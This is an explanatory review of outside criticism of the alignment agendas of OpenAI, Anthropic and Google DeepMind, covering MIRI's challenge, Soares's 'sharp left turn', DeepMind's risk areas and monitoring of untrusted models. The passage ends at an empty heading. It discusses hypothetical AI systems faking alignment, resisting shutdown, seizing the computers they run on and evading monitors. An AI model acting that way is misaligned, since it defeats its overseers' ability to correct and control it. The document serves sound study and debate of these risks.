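# Outside criticism of how frontier AI developers divide the alignment problem, 2023 to 2026

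## What the developers published and who answered

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, including in situations its training did not cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, have published safety agendas, which describe the technical safety problems they expect and how they will work on them. Four of these agendas, dating from August 2022 to April 2025, are at the centre of a long dispute. Each divides alignment into parts, and researchers outside the companies have objected to the division itself as well as to the progress on the parts. Some say the division omits the hardest part, some say it puts testing and monitoring in place of that part, and some say it leaves too much to AI systems that do not exist yet. Others see the agendas mainly as good publicity.

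### OpenAI's plan and MIRI's challenge

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, appeared three months before ChatGPT. It covered the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and proposed three methods: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate AI, and training AI to do alignment research.

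Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was already OpenAI's main method. People compare a model's answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. OpenAI reported that people preferred the result, InstructGPT, to a model 100 times larger without this training. The fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. OpenAI did not expect this to be enough for AGI, because the method relies on people being able to judge the work. Where they cannot, a model may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

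The AI-assisted evaluation pillar is a form of scalable oversight, the field's term for methods that let people supervise AI on work they cannot easily check. In one OpenAI experiment, a model wrote critical comments on summaries, and people who had the comments found 50% more flaws. The gain held for summaries deliberately written to be plausible but wrong.

The approach depends most on its remaining pillar, automated alignment research. Leike and his co-authors knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable the systems became, and thought that finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed to build a system that does alignment research faster and better than people, and to let it do more and more of the work on its successors while human researchers review the results. They believed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, and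 that a fairly narrow system with human-level skill in the relevant fields would be enough and would be easier to align than a general one.

Several objections that outsiders later pressed appear in OpenAI's own list of limitations. OpenAI wrote that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with a training signal, and that the least capable model that could help with the research might already be too dangerous. It said it was underinvesting in robustness (good behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs) and in interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations). It also named the question of whose intentions the systems should follow, but did not address it.

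The best-known early answer came in December 2022 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for far longer than the companies and is among the most pessimistic about it. Rob wrote *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* on behalf of two MIRI colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish a plan but disagreed with the plan, which they summed up as "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither had one, while Soares guessed that individuals there had pieces of plans that their organisations had not agreed on. They argued that writing a plan down is useful even if events don't follow it, because the company has to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where outsiders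 can look for inconsistencies and the company can notice when new evidence undercuts an assumption.

Rob also asked readers to write their own critiques of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published any. One commenter answered each pillar with an older essay of his own. Another, after about two hours' thought, complained that OpenAI had named assumptions but given no procedure for finding out if they had failed. The plan seemed to him to require either that OpenAI hold back each new model until it had aligned the last one, or that an unaligned model do no irreparable harm in the meantime, and he saw no sign that OpenAI had the organisational means to hold models back. He called it a "meta-plan" to build something to make us smarter and then try again. A reply from OpenAI's side welcomed the criticism and pointed to a longer defence.

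When asked for its own plan for solving alignment, MIRI said it did not currently have one. It had committed fully to its research directions of 2017 to 2020, concluded that they were moving too slowly, and was now funding anything with "even a tiny scrap of hope". MIRI was not trying to build AGI, and its lack of a plan does not make OpenAI's any better. But by its own account, no known plan met the standard by which it rejected OpenAI's.

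### Anthropic's portfolio and Superalignment

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, published its agenda, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), three months after the challenge, which may or may not have prompted it. The agenda is only loosely a plan in MIRI's sense. Anthropic wrote that it had "little attachment" to its plans, which it likened to short-term bets, and it divided the problem by how hard alignment might turn out to be.

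Anthropic described three scenarios and a different job for itself in each. In the optimistic one, RLHF and Constitutional AI (training on feedback that an AI gives by reference to written principles) are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic would speed up beneficial uses. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic would look for safe training methods. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people or instil values in it, so the right course is not to build it, and Anthropic would gather evidence to persuade the world to stop. Anthropic added that the pessimistic scenario may look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so developers should assume they might be in the pessimistic one until they have sufficient evidence otherwise.

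Across these scenarios Anthropic sorted its research into three types. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research produces training methods such as RLHF, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods really work. It then listed six directions:

- mechanistic interpretability, or reverse-engineering a network into algorithms that people can follow;
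- scalable oversight;
- rewarding a model for sound steps and not only for results;
- generalisation, meaning how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations;
- deliberately producing dangerous traits in small models in order to study them;
- effects on society.

The directions depend on one another. Anthropic expected that if oversight worked, it would have models that passed even very hard tests, but such a model might be aligned or only pretending to be. It thought only interpretability had a realistic chance of showing which.

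In his public note *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak found the agenda unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives, an omission that has little to do with any of the six directions. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Anthropic had written about the trade-off in working on the most advanced models, but it had not explained why its own people would resist those incentives.

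In July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a narrower and more ambitious project, run by a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team's goal was to align superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields that matter, and OpenAI said current alignment techniques would not scale to it. The automated researcher, one of three pillars in 2022, was now the focus of the whole project. OpenAI would build a "roughly human-level" alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computation, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, summarizes the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher first and then "using it to solve the rest of the problem".

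OpenAI proposed three steps for aligning that first researcher. It would develop a training method, using scalable oversight and research on how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. It would validate the model with automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internals. Finally, it would stress-test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that its methods caught them. The plan therefore included robustness and interpretability, which had been neglected in 2022. OpenAI gave itself four years and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, but it did not keep that pledge. It also said that a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community, a standard that critics have since been able to hold against it.

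### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

The longest of the four agendas came last. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sorted dangers by the kind of remedy they call for:

- misuse, where a user sets the AI to do harm;
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the AI does not know that harm will follow;
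- structural risks, where harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting and no single one is at fault.

"Knowingly" here covers any cause of the harm that one could in principle find in the system or its training, including a bias the model could not put into words. A system that designs a compound without foreseeing its destructive properties has made a mistake.

They set aside two of the four areas, mistakes and structural risks. They argued that ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and that structural risks need new norms and institutions that a developer cannot supply. Because the agenda sorts risks by remedy, some familiar dangers have no heading of their own. Loss of human control, for instance, falls partly under misuse, partly under misalignment and, where it happens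 gradually, partly under the structural risks that the agenda does not cover.

DeepMind describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. "Amplified oversight", DeepMind's term for scalable oversight, might have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, and "robust training" extends that supervision to unusual inputs on which the model is likely to fail. The second assumes that training has not fully worked and treats the model as an untrusted insider with limited access. A monitor that takes little compute reads the model's output and passes suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that takes more. Shah and colleagues wrote that the two lines do not substitute for each other once AI systems start aligning their successors, because an aligned model will "try its best" at that job, while containment only stops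 a misaligned one from doing severe harm.

The agenda rests on five stated assumptions:

- AI development continues within the current paradigm of learning and search at growing scale.
- Capabilities do not stop at the human level.
- Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible.
- AI that automates research may speed up progress, which speeds up research again.
- Capability rises roughly smoothly with inputs such as computation and research effort.

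DeepMind's approach relies most on the assumption of continuity, that AI capabilities will improve smoothly. This assumption lets DeepMind plan for the next few increases in scale and postpone superintelligence, because it expects to see later dangers before they arrive. Samuel Albanie, who worked mostly on the paper's assumptions, told Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that progress is assumed to be smooth relative to inputs, not time. If research effort grows explosively, people can still have very little time to respond. He also said that one purpose of publishing was to expose the approach to criticism.

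Shah and colleagues' decision to defer "goal drift", in which a model's aims shift as it learns while in use, is already dated. They deferred it partly because models learned new things from few examples far less well than people do, and they cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of that skill. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, in "Claude Opus 5", reported a verified 97.5% for that model on the original version. Solving puzzles is not the same as revising one's goals, but Shah and colleagues said they would watch for this kind of signal.

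| Agenda | Main division | Omitted or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2022 | Human feedback; AI-assisted evaluation; AI that does alignment research | Whose intentions AI should follow; little on robustness and interpretability |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Three scenarios of difficulty; three types of research; six directions | A fixed plan; binding commitments, promised for later |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Train an automated alignment researcher; validate it; stress-test the pipeline | Methods for aligning superintelligence itself, left largely to the automated researcher |
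| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks; two lines of defence against misalignment | Mistakes, structural risks, goal drift, superintelligence |

### Agendas and frontier safety frameworks

The companies have also published frontier safety frameworks, and arguments about these often get mixed with arguments about research agendas. A frontier safety framework is a company policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. It describes what the company will do if a model turns out to be able to, say, help a novice build a biological weapon, whereas an agenda describes what researchers hope to find out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR itself, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and dates the first such policy to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write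 one, and METR counted twelve published policies by March 2025.

The three developers' safety frameworks have much the same structure, according to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison hosted by the site AISafety.info. Each company tests for dangerous abilities in biology, cyberattack and automated AI research, and adds safeguards before release if it finds them. The frameworks rely mainly on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, rather than alignment assessments, which test how it is inclined to behave, for example whether it deceives. In 2025 all three dealt more with misuse than with misalignment. Their commitments also varied in firmness. OpenAI said it would pause training at its "critical" level, while DeepMind said only that it might put development on hold, and that its adoption of the protocols could depend on whether others adopted them too. DeepMind's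 framework also requires a safety case before general release of a model that has reached a threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind's agenda uses the framework to deal with misuse and leaves misalignment mostly to research.

### Who the critics are

Much of the criticism comes from nonprofit researchers and from people who post on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in the field come from it. These critics are outside the companies but connected to them. Under Rob's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why MIRI had not shown DeepMind and Anthropic a draft. Another answered that a norm of sharing drafts had already kept important criticism from appearing. MIRI replied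 that it had sent the companies many other drafts and expected to send more, and that the people whose norms mattered here formed "a smallish professional network". One participant guessed that more than half of the forum's regular commenters might get a substantive answer from the companies' staff by sending a few emails. Another worried that because people take MIRI seriously whatever it writes, a flawed criticism from MIRI can silence less established people who disagree.

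Funding and careers also link the developers to their outside critics. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has funded MIRI. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT research, went on to found the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. METR's position is particularly mixed because it reports on a type of policy that it invented. Agreement among people with these ties is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, though the ties don't make their arguments wrong.

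Former employees know most about how the agendas worked in practice, but they often have a stake in a competitor. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, publicly criticized its priorities, and joined Anthropic. Academics are more independent but have less access. Anthropic has argued that serious safety research on large models requires developing them in-house. If so, university critics can only partly test the companies' published claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute has public funding and its own technical staff, which makes it the least financially dependent of these groups, but it too relies on developers for access to models before release.

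## The charge that the hardest part is left out

MIRI's complaint about OpenAI's plan rests on a more general argument, which critics have since made against the other agendas too. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers tune and test their alignment methods on systems whose failures people can survive and correct.
2. The case that matters most is a system that can do irreversible harm.
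3. Good behaviour in the first setting need not carry over to the second.
4. Progress on the parts that developers can work on now is therefore weak evidence about the problem as a whole.

Developers partly accept this criticism. Shah and colleagues write that for most risks a company can release its technology in stages, watch for trouble and fix what it finds, but that this is "insufficient" when the harm could be severe for humanity. As an example of the alternative, they cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. Shah and colleagues do not claim to have a comparable theory of trained AI systems. The dispute is therefore mostly about premise 3 and how much developers can learn about a dangerous system by testing a harmless one.

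If a developer runs 1,000 tests, drawn at random from one range of situations, and the model passes them all, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate in that range is below about 0.3%. A model that failed 0.3% of the time would pass all 1,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). This bound is useful, but a model that fails at that rate and takes a million actions a day will fail about 3,000 times a day.

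Now suppose 1% of the situations the model meets in use are of a kind no test covered, such as a real opportunity to seize control of the computers it runs on. The failure rate there could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the 1,000 passes don't narrow that range. The upper bound on the overall failure rate becomes 0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.3%. With a million clean tests instead of a thousand, the first term nearly vanishes, but the total is still just over 1%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from situations the developer could not test, and those may be the ones where a failure is irreversible. To reduce that uncertainty, the developer needs a reason to think the model will behave in the untested situations as it did in the tested ones.

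### Soares and the "sharp left turn"

Nate Soares of MIRI gave the best-known argument that an AI's alignment will not keep up with its capabilities. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some developer will eventually have an AI that starts to perform well far outside the situations it met in training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. It would probably not need explicit training in its most impressive skills, just as humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares called this moment a "sharp left turn" and expected the system's capabilities, but not its alignment, to carry over to the new domains.

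His main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led them to pass on more of their genes. When humans later became able to reason about reproduction, they still did not eat or have sex in order to spread their genes, and they invented condoms. An observer who had watched early humans eat and breed and concluded that they were "aligned" with genetic fitness would have been wrong, but the early humans' behaviour would not have exposed the mistake.

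Soares thinks the same will happen with AI because systems are pulled more strongly towards general competence than towards the aims their developers intend. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, since those lessons rest on a simple logical structure. He therefore pictures general competence as a well that systems slide into from many starting points. He also argues that competence directly undermines some of the training. A system with almost any goal will pursue it better if it keeps running, so a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown, and a trained habit of accepting shutdown has to compete with that reason.

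He described a fictional company, OpenMind, to show how this would look from the inside. OpenMind trains its systems in video games and simulations to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. It also trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects. The systems learn to answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer other questions. OpenMind's staff conclude that alignment was easy and that they had lucked into a solution. Then one of the systems takes the left turn, and its training to accept shutdown stops working even though its training to reason better still works.

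One objection is that this prediction can't be tested, because every good result before the turn is compatible with it. Soares anticipated this and named in advance some results that he would not find reassuring, such as language models that answer moral questions well, because he expected scores on measures of alignment to rise and give "a false sense of security". He conceded that people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, and he called this property of his view inconvenient. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a left turn, but he could not say beforehand which levels. This is a weakness in the argument, because Soares and his opponents predict much the same observations until the turn, so the record of well-behaved models can't be used to decide between them.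 But the weakness follows from premises 1 and 2, not from an attempt to protect the theory from evidence, since a failure that appears only when a system can do great harm will not appear in a safe test.

Soares applied the argument to particular research programmes in July 2022, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. By his count, at least nine of the approaches he discussed either assumed the problem away or tried to get around it. He wrote most of the discussion as imaginary dialogues and warned that he was probably misrepresenting people. His examples included Shah and Neel Nanda, who later worked on DeepMind's agenda. The post appeared a month before OpenAI published the first of the four agendas, so it criticised individual researchers' ideas rather than company documents.

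A disagreement about where capabilities come from underlies several of these dialogues. As Soares presents the view of the researcher Vivek Hebbar, every training step makes a system a little more capable and a little better behaved, so a developer with a sound measure of good behaviour could keep training until the system was both capable and well behaved. Soares answered that many of the gains will come from somewhere other than training, just as much of what humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. He made the same reply to a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge, in which developers train a second system to report what the main AI knows, so that they learn at once if it begins to contemplate deception. If the main AI improves other than through training, developers may have no training step at which to correct it, and the reporting system may be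 unable to interpret the main AI's new concepts.

Soares compared the problem to mastering any other scientific field and did not think it was extraordinarily difficult. He blamed its neglect, predicting "death by problem not assailed". He praised everyone he criticised and said much of their work was worth doing as a backup. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on truthful AI was Soares's first example, accepted that it did not attack the hard part and had never been meant to. He said he could not yet see the hard part clearly, and that attacking it too early might produce work that missed the point. He did not dispute Soares's premises, but defended a division of labour in which people work on what they can make progress on and check back regularly.

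### A more optimistic version

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar charge in 2023 without sharing MIRI's outlook. He estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team. He found little in the field's work that addressed the core of the problem. He considered some of it, including MIRI's, to be theory with no connection to real models, and some to be techniques that might work now but would predictably fail on superhuman systems.

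His reason for expecting that failure is simpler than Soares's, and it requires no sudden jump or hidden goals. Current methods rely on human supervision, and developers cannot reliably train away bad behaviour that they cannot reliably detect. If a future model that helps to run a business proposes a long and intricate series of actions, its owner may be unable to tell whether the plan breaks the law. He thought the companies' approach, extending human feedback with AI help and solving problems as they come up, was the closest thing to a plausible plan. But he thought this approach should be the fallback, and found it embarrassing that the field had nothing better.

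Yet Aschenbrenner was optimistic, because he saw alignment as a machine learning problem that people can study experimentally. He wanted researchers to run experiments on current models that share the core difficulty of the real case, for example by testing methods that work without human labels. He accepted that today's methods need not carry over to dangerous systems (premise 3), but not that work on today's models is therefore weak evidence. Researchers can learn more from experiments designed around the gap between the two settings than from a high score on an ordinary test. OpenAI conceded the supervision problem that July, when it launched Superalignment and said that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

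### What DeepMind set aside

The DeepMind agenda gave critics an explicit passage to point to. Shah and colleagues target AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their approach covers chatbots, agents, systems that reason or form new ideas, and AI that partly improves itself, but they are "setting aside goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence as future work". Someone persuaded by Soares would see this as postponing the hardest part. In his left turn, as a system's abilities grow, its aims diverge from what its developers trained, and the first systems to emerge after this happens may be well beyond the 99th percentile.

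Elsewhere in the paper Shah and colleagues take premise 3 seriously. They list four ways to argue that a system is not dangerously misaligned:

- **Inability:** it could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Developers can show this now, but perhaps not for much longer.
- **Supervision:** it might try, but the developer would notice and intervene.
- **Incentives:** its training rewarded the intended goal, so it should be pursuing that goal.
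- **Understanding:** analysis of the model's workings shows that it produces only safe outputs.

They say the incentives argument faces a significant challenge when a system meets situations unlike its training, because it is unclear how anyone could show that training covered enough such situations. This is the 1% term in the calculation above. They also say they are far from being able to make the understanding argument. Once the inability argument no longer holds, only supervision is close to usable, and the AI systems doing the supervising may themselves be misaligned.

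Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the paper in *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025). He praised DeepMind at length for publishing it and for saying openly what it deferred, but suspected that DeepMind was already wrong to think goal drift was not happening soon. His main objection was to the part of the agenda meant to produce an aligned model. He described amplified oversight as a plan to detect misalignment, train the model until it stopped doing whatever developers could detect, and hope that this made it robustly aligned rather than "teaching it to look aligned". DeepMind intends robust training to narrow that gap, but Mowshowitz thought that the problem mostly seemed unsolvable, and that alignment would matter most in situations outside the training range.

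He also suggested a way to test part of premise 3 early. Nobody can yet study people supervising AI far more capable than themselves in every field, but researchers could choose less capable people, such as people who cannot code judging coding work with AI assistance, or people with no training in economics judging graduate-level economics, and measure how well they do. A poor result would count against amplified oversight now, but a good result would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the AI in the experiment would probably not be trying to mislead its judges, whereas a misaligned system might.

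Shah and colleagues at DeepMind favour methods that fit into current training and could be used at short notice, because powerful AI may arrive soon. They acknowledge that other approaches have stronger theoretical guarantees but doubt that these will be ready in time, and they recommend that someone invest in long-term research. Mowshowitz replied that if everyone with resources reasons this way, nobody does the long-term research. He did not expect universities to fill the gap, and he thought DeepMind was a good place for that research.

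### Whether progress is gradual enough to learn from

DeepMind justifies postponing the most capable systems by assuming that AI progress will be continuous. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to replacing all human economic activity, there would very likely be some major problem they had failed to foresee. By 2025 OpenAI had also come to describe AGI as continuous progress rather than a single moment, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

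Mowshowitz called DeepMind's assumption that progress will be gradual "scary as all hell". He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already fairly discontinuous jumps, at least from outside OpenAI, and he expected larger ones once AI speeds up AI research. He found it unclear how big a jump would break the assumption and how heavily DeepMind was relying on it. He agreed that DeepMind should plan mostly for gradual progress, but he also wanted a plan for sudden jumps that settles in advance who can halt work, who must, and what happens next. People under commercial pressure with very little time are unlikely to work that out well.

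He also objected that gradual progress in capability can still produce sudden changes in behaviour and in risk. By his account, DeepMind itself names such threshold effects as the strongest counterargument. They can arise when a harmful project needs many steps in a row to succeed. If it needs 20, an AI that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the project about 1% of the time, compared with 12% for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 82% for one that is right 99% of the time. A developer who tested single steps would see steady improvement while the risk of the whole project went from negligible to serious within a few model generations. A developer who measured the 20-step project directly would see the rise coming, so the example does not refute continuity, but it does show that continuity helps only developers who measure the right thing.

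DeepMind's answer to premise 3 predates its paper. In 2022, Shah replied to Soares's list of plans that the work he had in mind did not engage much with the sharp left turn because he thought the scenario unlikely, and he defended choosing problems this way. He denied ignoring a danger merely because it would be hopeless. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had put in the same imaginary dialogue, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% and objected mainly to Soares's confidence. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page links to a critical examination of the idea by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and two colleagues, and to a post by Ethan Perez and Nanda on the possibility of seeing such turns coming. Krakovna, Varma and Nanda all later worked on the DeepMind agenda, so the team knew the argument well when it adopted continuity.

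One of the paper's authors has since given a more precise reply in an online discussion, accepting that a method must at some point transfer from AI systems that cannot take over to systems that can, and that developers need to have dealt with the relevant problems by then. But the author thought this step would be much smaller than the distance from Gemini 3, a Google model of 2025, to superintelligence. This reply accepts premises 1 and 2 but denies that the gap in premise 3 is wide. Developers still face the difficult task of recognising the last system that cannot take over while they still have it, and a threshold effect could make that harder.

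### Whether the argument is too vague

Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, objected instead that Soares's argument was too vague to engage with, even though he had spent years around MIRI and believed he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it. Soares had said that capabilities would come from new sources and that alignment would fail to follow, but he had not said what the AI would be doing internally when this happened or why particular methods would fail. Christiano thought that researchers make progress by finding the hardest difficulties they can state concretely and working on those, while accepting that others will turn up.

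Christiano himself suggested four ways an AI might gain abilities other than by ordinary training. It might search internally for useful ideas and strategies. Patterns inside the network might compete until the most influential ones dominate its behaviour. The AI might reason about how to think better, or it might start to use new algorithms that carry risks of their own. Christiano thought some of these were real problems but none was fatal. In the last two cases, for instance, a system that was aligned up to that point would be trying to stay aligned, much as people worry about whether their successors will share their values. He asked for a specific computation that would defeat his methods, or a more precise reason to expect unknown cases to be much worse than the ones he could write down.

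John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that stating the problem faithfully might be the hard part, in which case people who work only on what they can already state will miss it. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant cases in which a particular approach failed for this reason, not a formal statement. He said he had not seen any, because existing approaches run into more basic trouble first. He did not deny that good behaviour might fail to carry over, but he thought Soares had not given researchers enough reason to believe it or enough detail to act on it. A vague warning is a poor guide to research, but the difficulty of describing a failure in advance is not evidence that it won't occur.

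Other critics attacked the evolutionary analogy, and with it the support for premise 3. One argued that evolution shaped human goals indirectly, by setting up a learning process and a system of rewards from which, with experience, each person's goals developed. On this view, the better comparison is between how a person learns and what that person comes to value. Another pointed out that modern people tell stories, make friends and enjoy food, as their ancestors did. Judged against ancestral behaviour rather than genetic fitness, human aims have carried over fairly well to a very different world, and AI developers, unlike evolution, can choose the environment in which their systems learn. These objections weaken the claim that alignment fails by default, but they offer limited reassurance, since modern people also take drugs and use birth control.

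Which comparison fits best may depend on how an AI works. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, presents both Soares's argument and the opposing case, that alignment carries over further than capabilities do. He reconciles them partly by noting that they assume different amounts of autonomy and supervision. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work. If he is right about why the two sides disagree, the premise becomes more worrying as companies let AI systems work for longer without a person checking the results.

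### Whether the companies have a plan

The Future of Life Institute looked in 2025 for published strategies on what it calls existential safety. Its summer review of seven companies found that none had presented a strategy for alignment or control with its own numerical estimate of the chance of success. The entry on DeepMind noted that superintelligence and strong recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly makes itself more capable, were outside the scope of DeepMind's paper. A later edition that year covered eight companies. It found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind explaining how they would ensure control or alignment of AGI, though all three had regularly updated their research and planning. It found no strategy from Meta or xAI, though both had begun to engage with the subject, and no public policy on existential risk from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai,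 a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had no explicit strategy yet but was working on one.

These findings cover only public documents, and they depend on what the institute counts as a strategy. It knew about DeepMind's long paper but classed it as a research agenda, which is also how Shah and colleagues describe it. The missing numbers are less surprising than they look, because bounding the chance that alignment fails requires estimating the failure rate in situations a company cannot test. The dispute over premise 3 is about whether anyone can do that. A precise figure published today would deserve suspicion, but a company could publish a rough estimate with its reasoning, which would let outsiders see which assumptions the estimate depends on most.

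The institute's summer review also records some admissions by the developers. In 2024 DeepMind's safety team said it was revising its approach because its main research bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". It also said that even perfect amplified oversight would not be enough when a system met situations unlike its training. The 2025 paper emphasizes robust training and monitoring in response to that gap. At Anthropic, Sam Bowman proposed in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) to surround early AGI with many largely independent checks and to concentrate on "catching and fixing misalignment" even if nobody solves alignment. He believed this could almost entirely remove the risk of unwittingly putting misaligned systems of about human expert level in a position to do severe harm, but said it largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. Bowman's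 reply narrows premise 2 by treating systems near human level as the ones that matter now. He thinks people may still be able to catch and correct these systems, but makes no such claim about systems far beyond human level.

The DeepMind author who answered the point about takeover also rejected the word "plan", which the author almost never uses for the paper because people in AI safety have given it a special meaning. The author had cited the paper only to rebut the claim that DeepMind intends to have AI systems do its alignment research for it. In the author's view, saying that DeepMind has no plan would be misleading but not factually wrong. The author also recalled that "novel risks from superintelligence" referred to dangers other than misalignment, and thought that the paper's defences against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, though surprises were certain. If that recollection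 is right, critics have read too much into the phrase. The continuity assumption still has a similar effect, because it leaves the most capable systems, and their misalignment, for later.

This reply is compatible with both the premises and the conclusion, since the author never claimed that the paper settles the whole problem. One critic answered that the Apollo and Manhattan projects had early roadmaps of possible solutions to their core difficulties, and the author said that by that standard the paper was a roadmap too. Another critic accepted that "approach" was a fair name but said a plan would also cover how likely amplified oversight is to fail, what DeepMind would do if it failed, and whether it would by then be too late to pause. The author replied that plans outside AI safety rarely include such estimates, citing the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control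 of atomic energy. The critic answered that everyone knew the nuclear arms race would resume if the Baruch Plan failed. He said he had little idea what DeepMind thought should happen next in its own case, and without knowing that he could not judge whether society should let the company go ahead.

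## What a purely technical agenda leaves to others

Soares and his allies think developers have postponed the hardest technical problem. Other critics, most of whom worry much less about superintelligence, object to developers' earlier decision to separate the technical problems of safety from the social ones and then work on the technical ones. They argue that whether an AI system harms anyone depends partly on who uses it, who checks its work and what pressure those people are under. DeepMind's agenda is the clearest case, because Shah and colleagues say where they drew the line and why.

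### Where DeepMind drew the line

Shah and colleagues limited their subject to severe harms, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". This excludes anything that already happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, even if an AI was driving. They also set aside mistakes and structural risks.

They trust ordinary safety engineering to prevent mistakes, and they argue that defences able to withstand an attacker should also stop accidents, which have no adversary behind them. They see two likely exceptions. An AI doing research might invent a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces might deploy unreliable AI because their rivals are doing so. Their remedies are more capable AI, automatic checks on each action before it takes effect, gradual rollout, and keeping AI out of the most dangerous settings.

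Their examples of structural risk include a gradual loss of human control and surveillance that makes a dictatorship permanent. They doubt that one technical solution could cover most of these risks, and think that even deciding what counts as a solution may take broad political debate. They also define structural risks as slow enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to respond. This offers limited reassurance, because they also assume in the same agenda that AI may speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to respond to anything.

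A more principled reason for concentrating on misalignment is that Shah and colleagues define it as a property of the model, so researchers can assess it for a given input by examining the model alone. To assess misuse, mistakes or structural risks, they have to look at how people are using the system. So DeepMind agrees with the critics about three of its four risk areas. Shah and colleagues also say that a model's goals may differ from one setting to another, so even for misalignment, someone has to know the setting to know which inputs to examine.

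The four areas also leave gaps. Albanie told Filan that the agenda does not explicitly handle harm that builds up from the actions of many people, none of whom does enough to stand out. Mowshowitz described a person who lets an AI make more and more decisions until they can no longer run their own life. Nobody has misused the AI, and it has neither made a mistake nor knowingly done harm. DeepMind would call this a structural risk, but its definition concerns interactions among many parties, and this case involves one person and one AI. Mowshowitz also suggested adding human mistakes to AI mistakes, to cover users who ask in good faith for the wrong thing and get it.

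### Who uses the research

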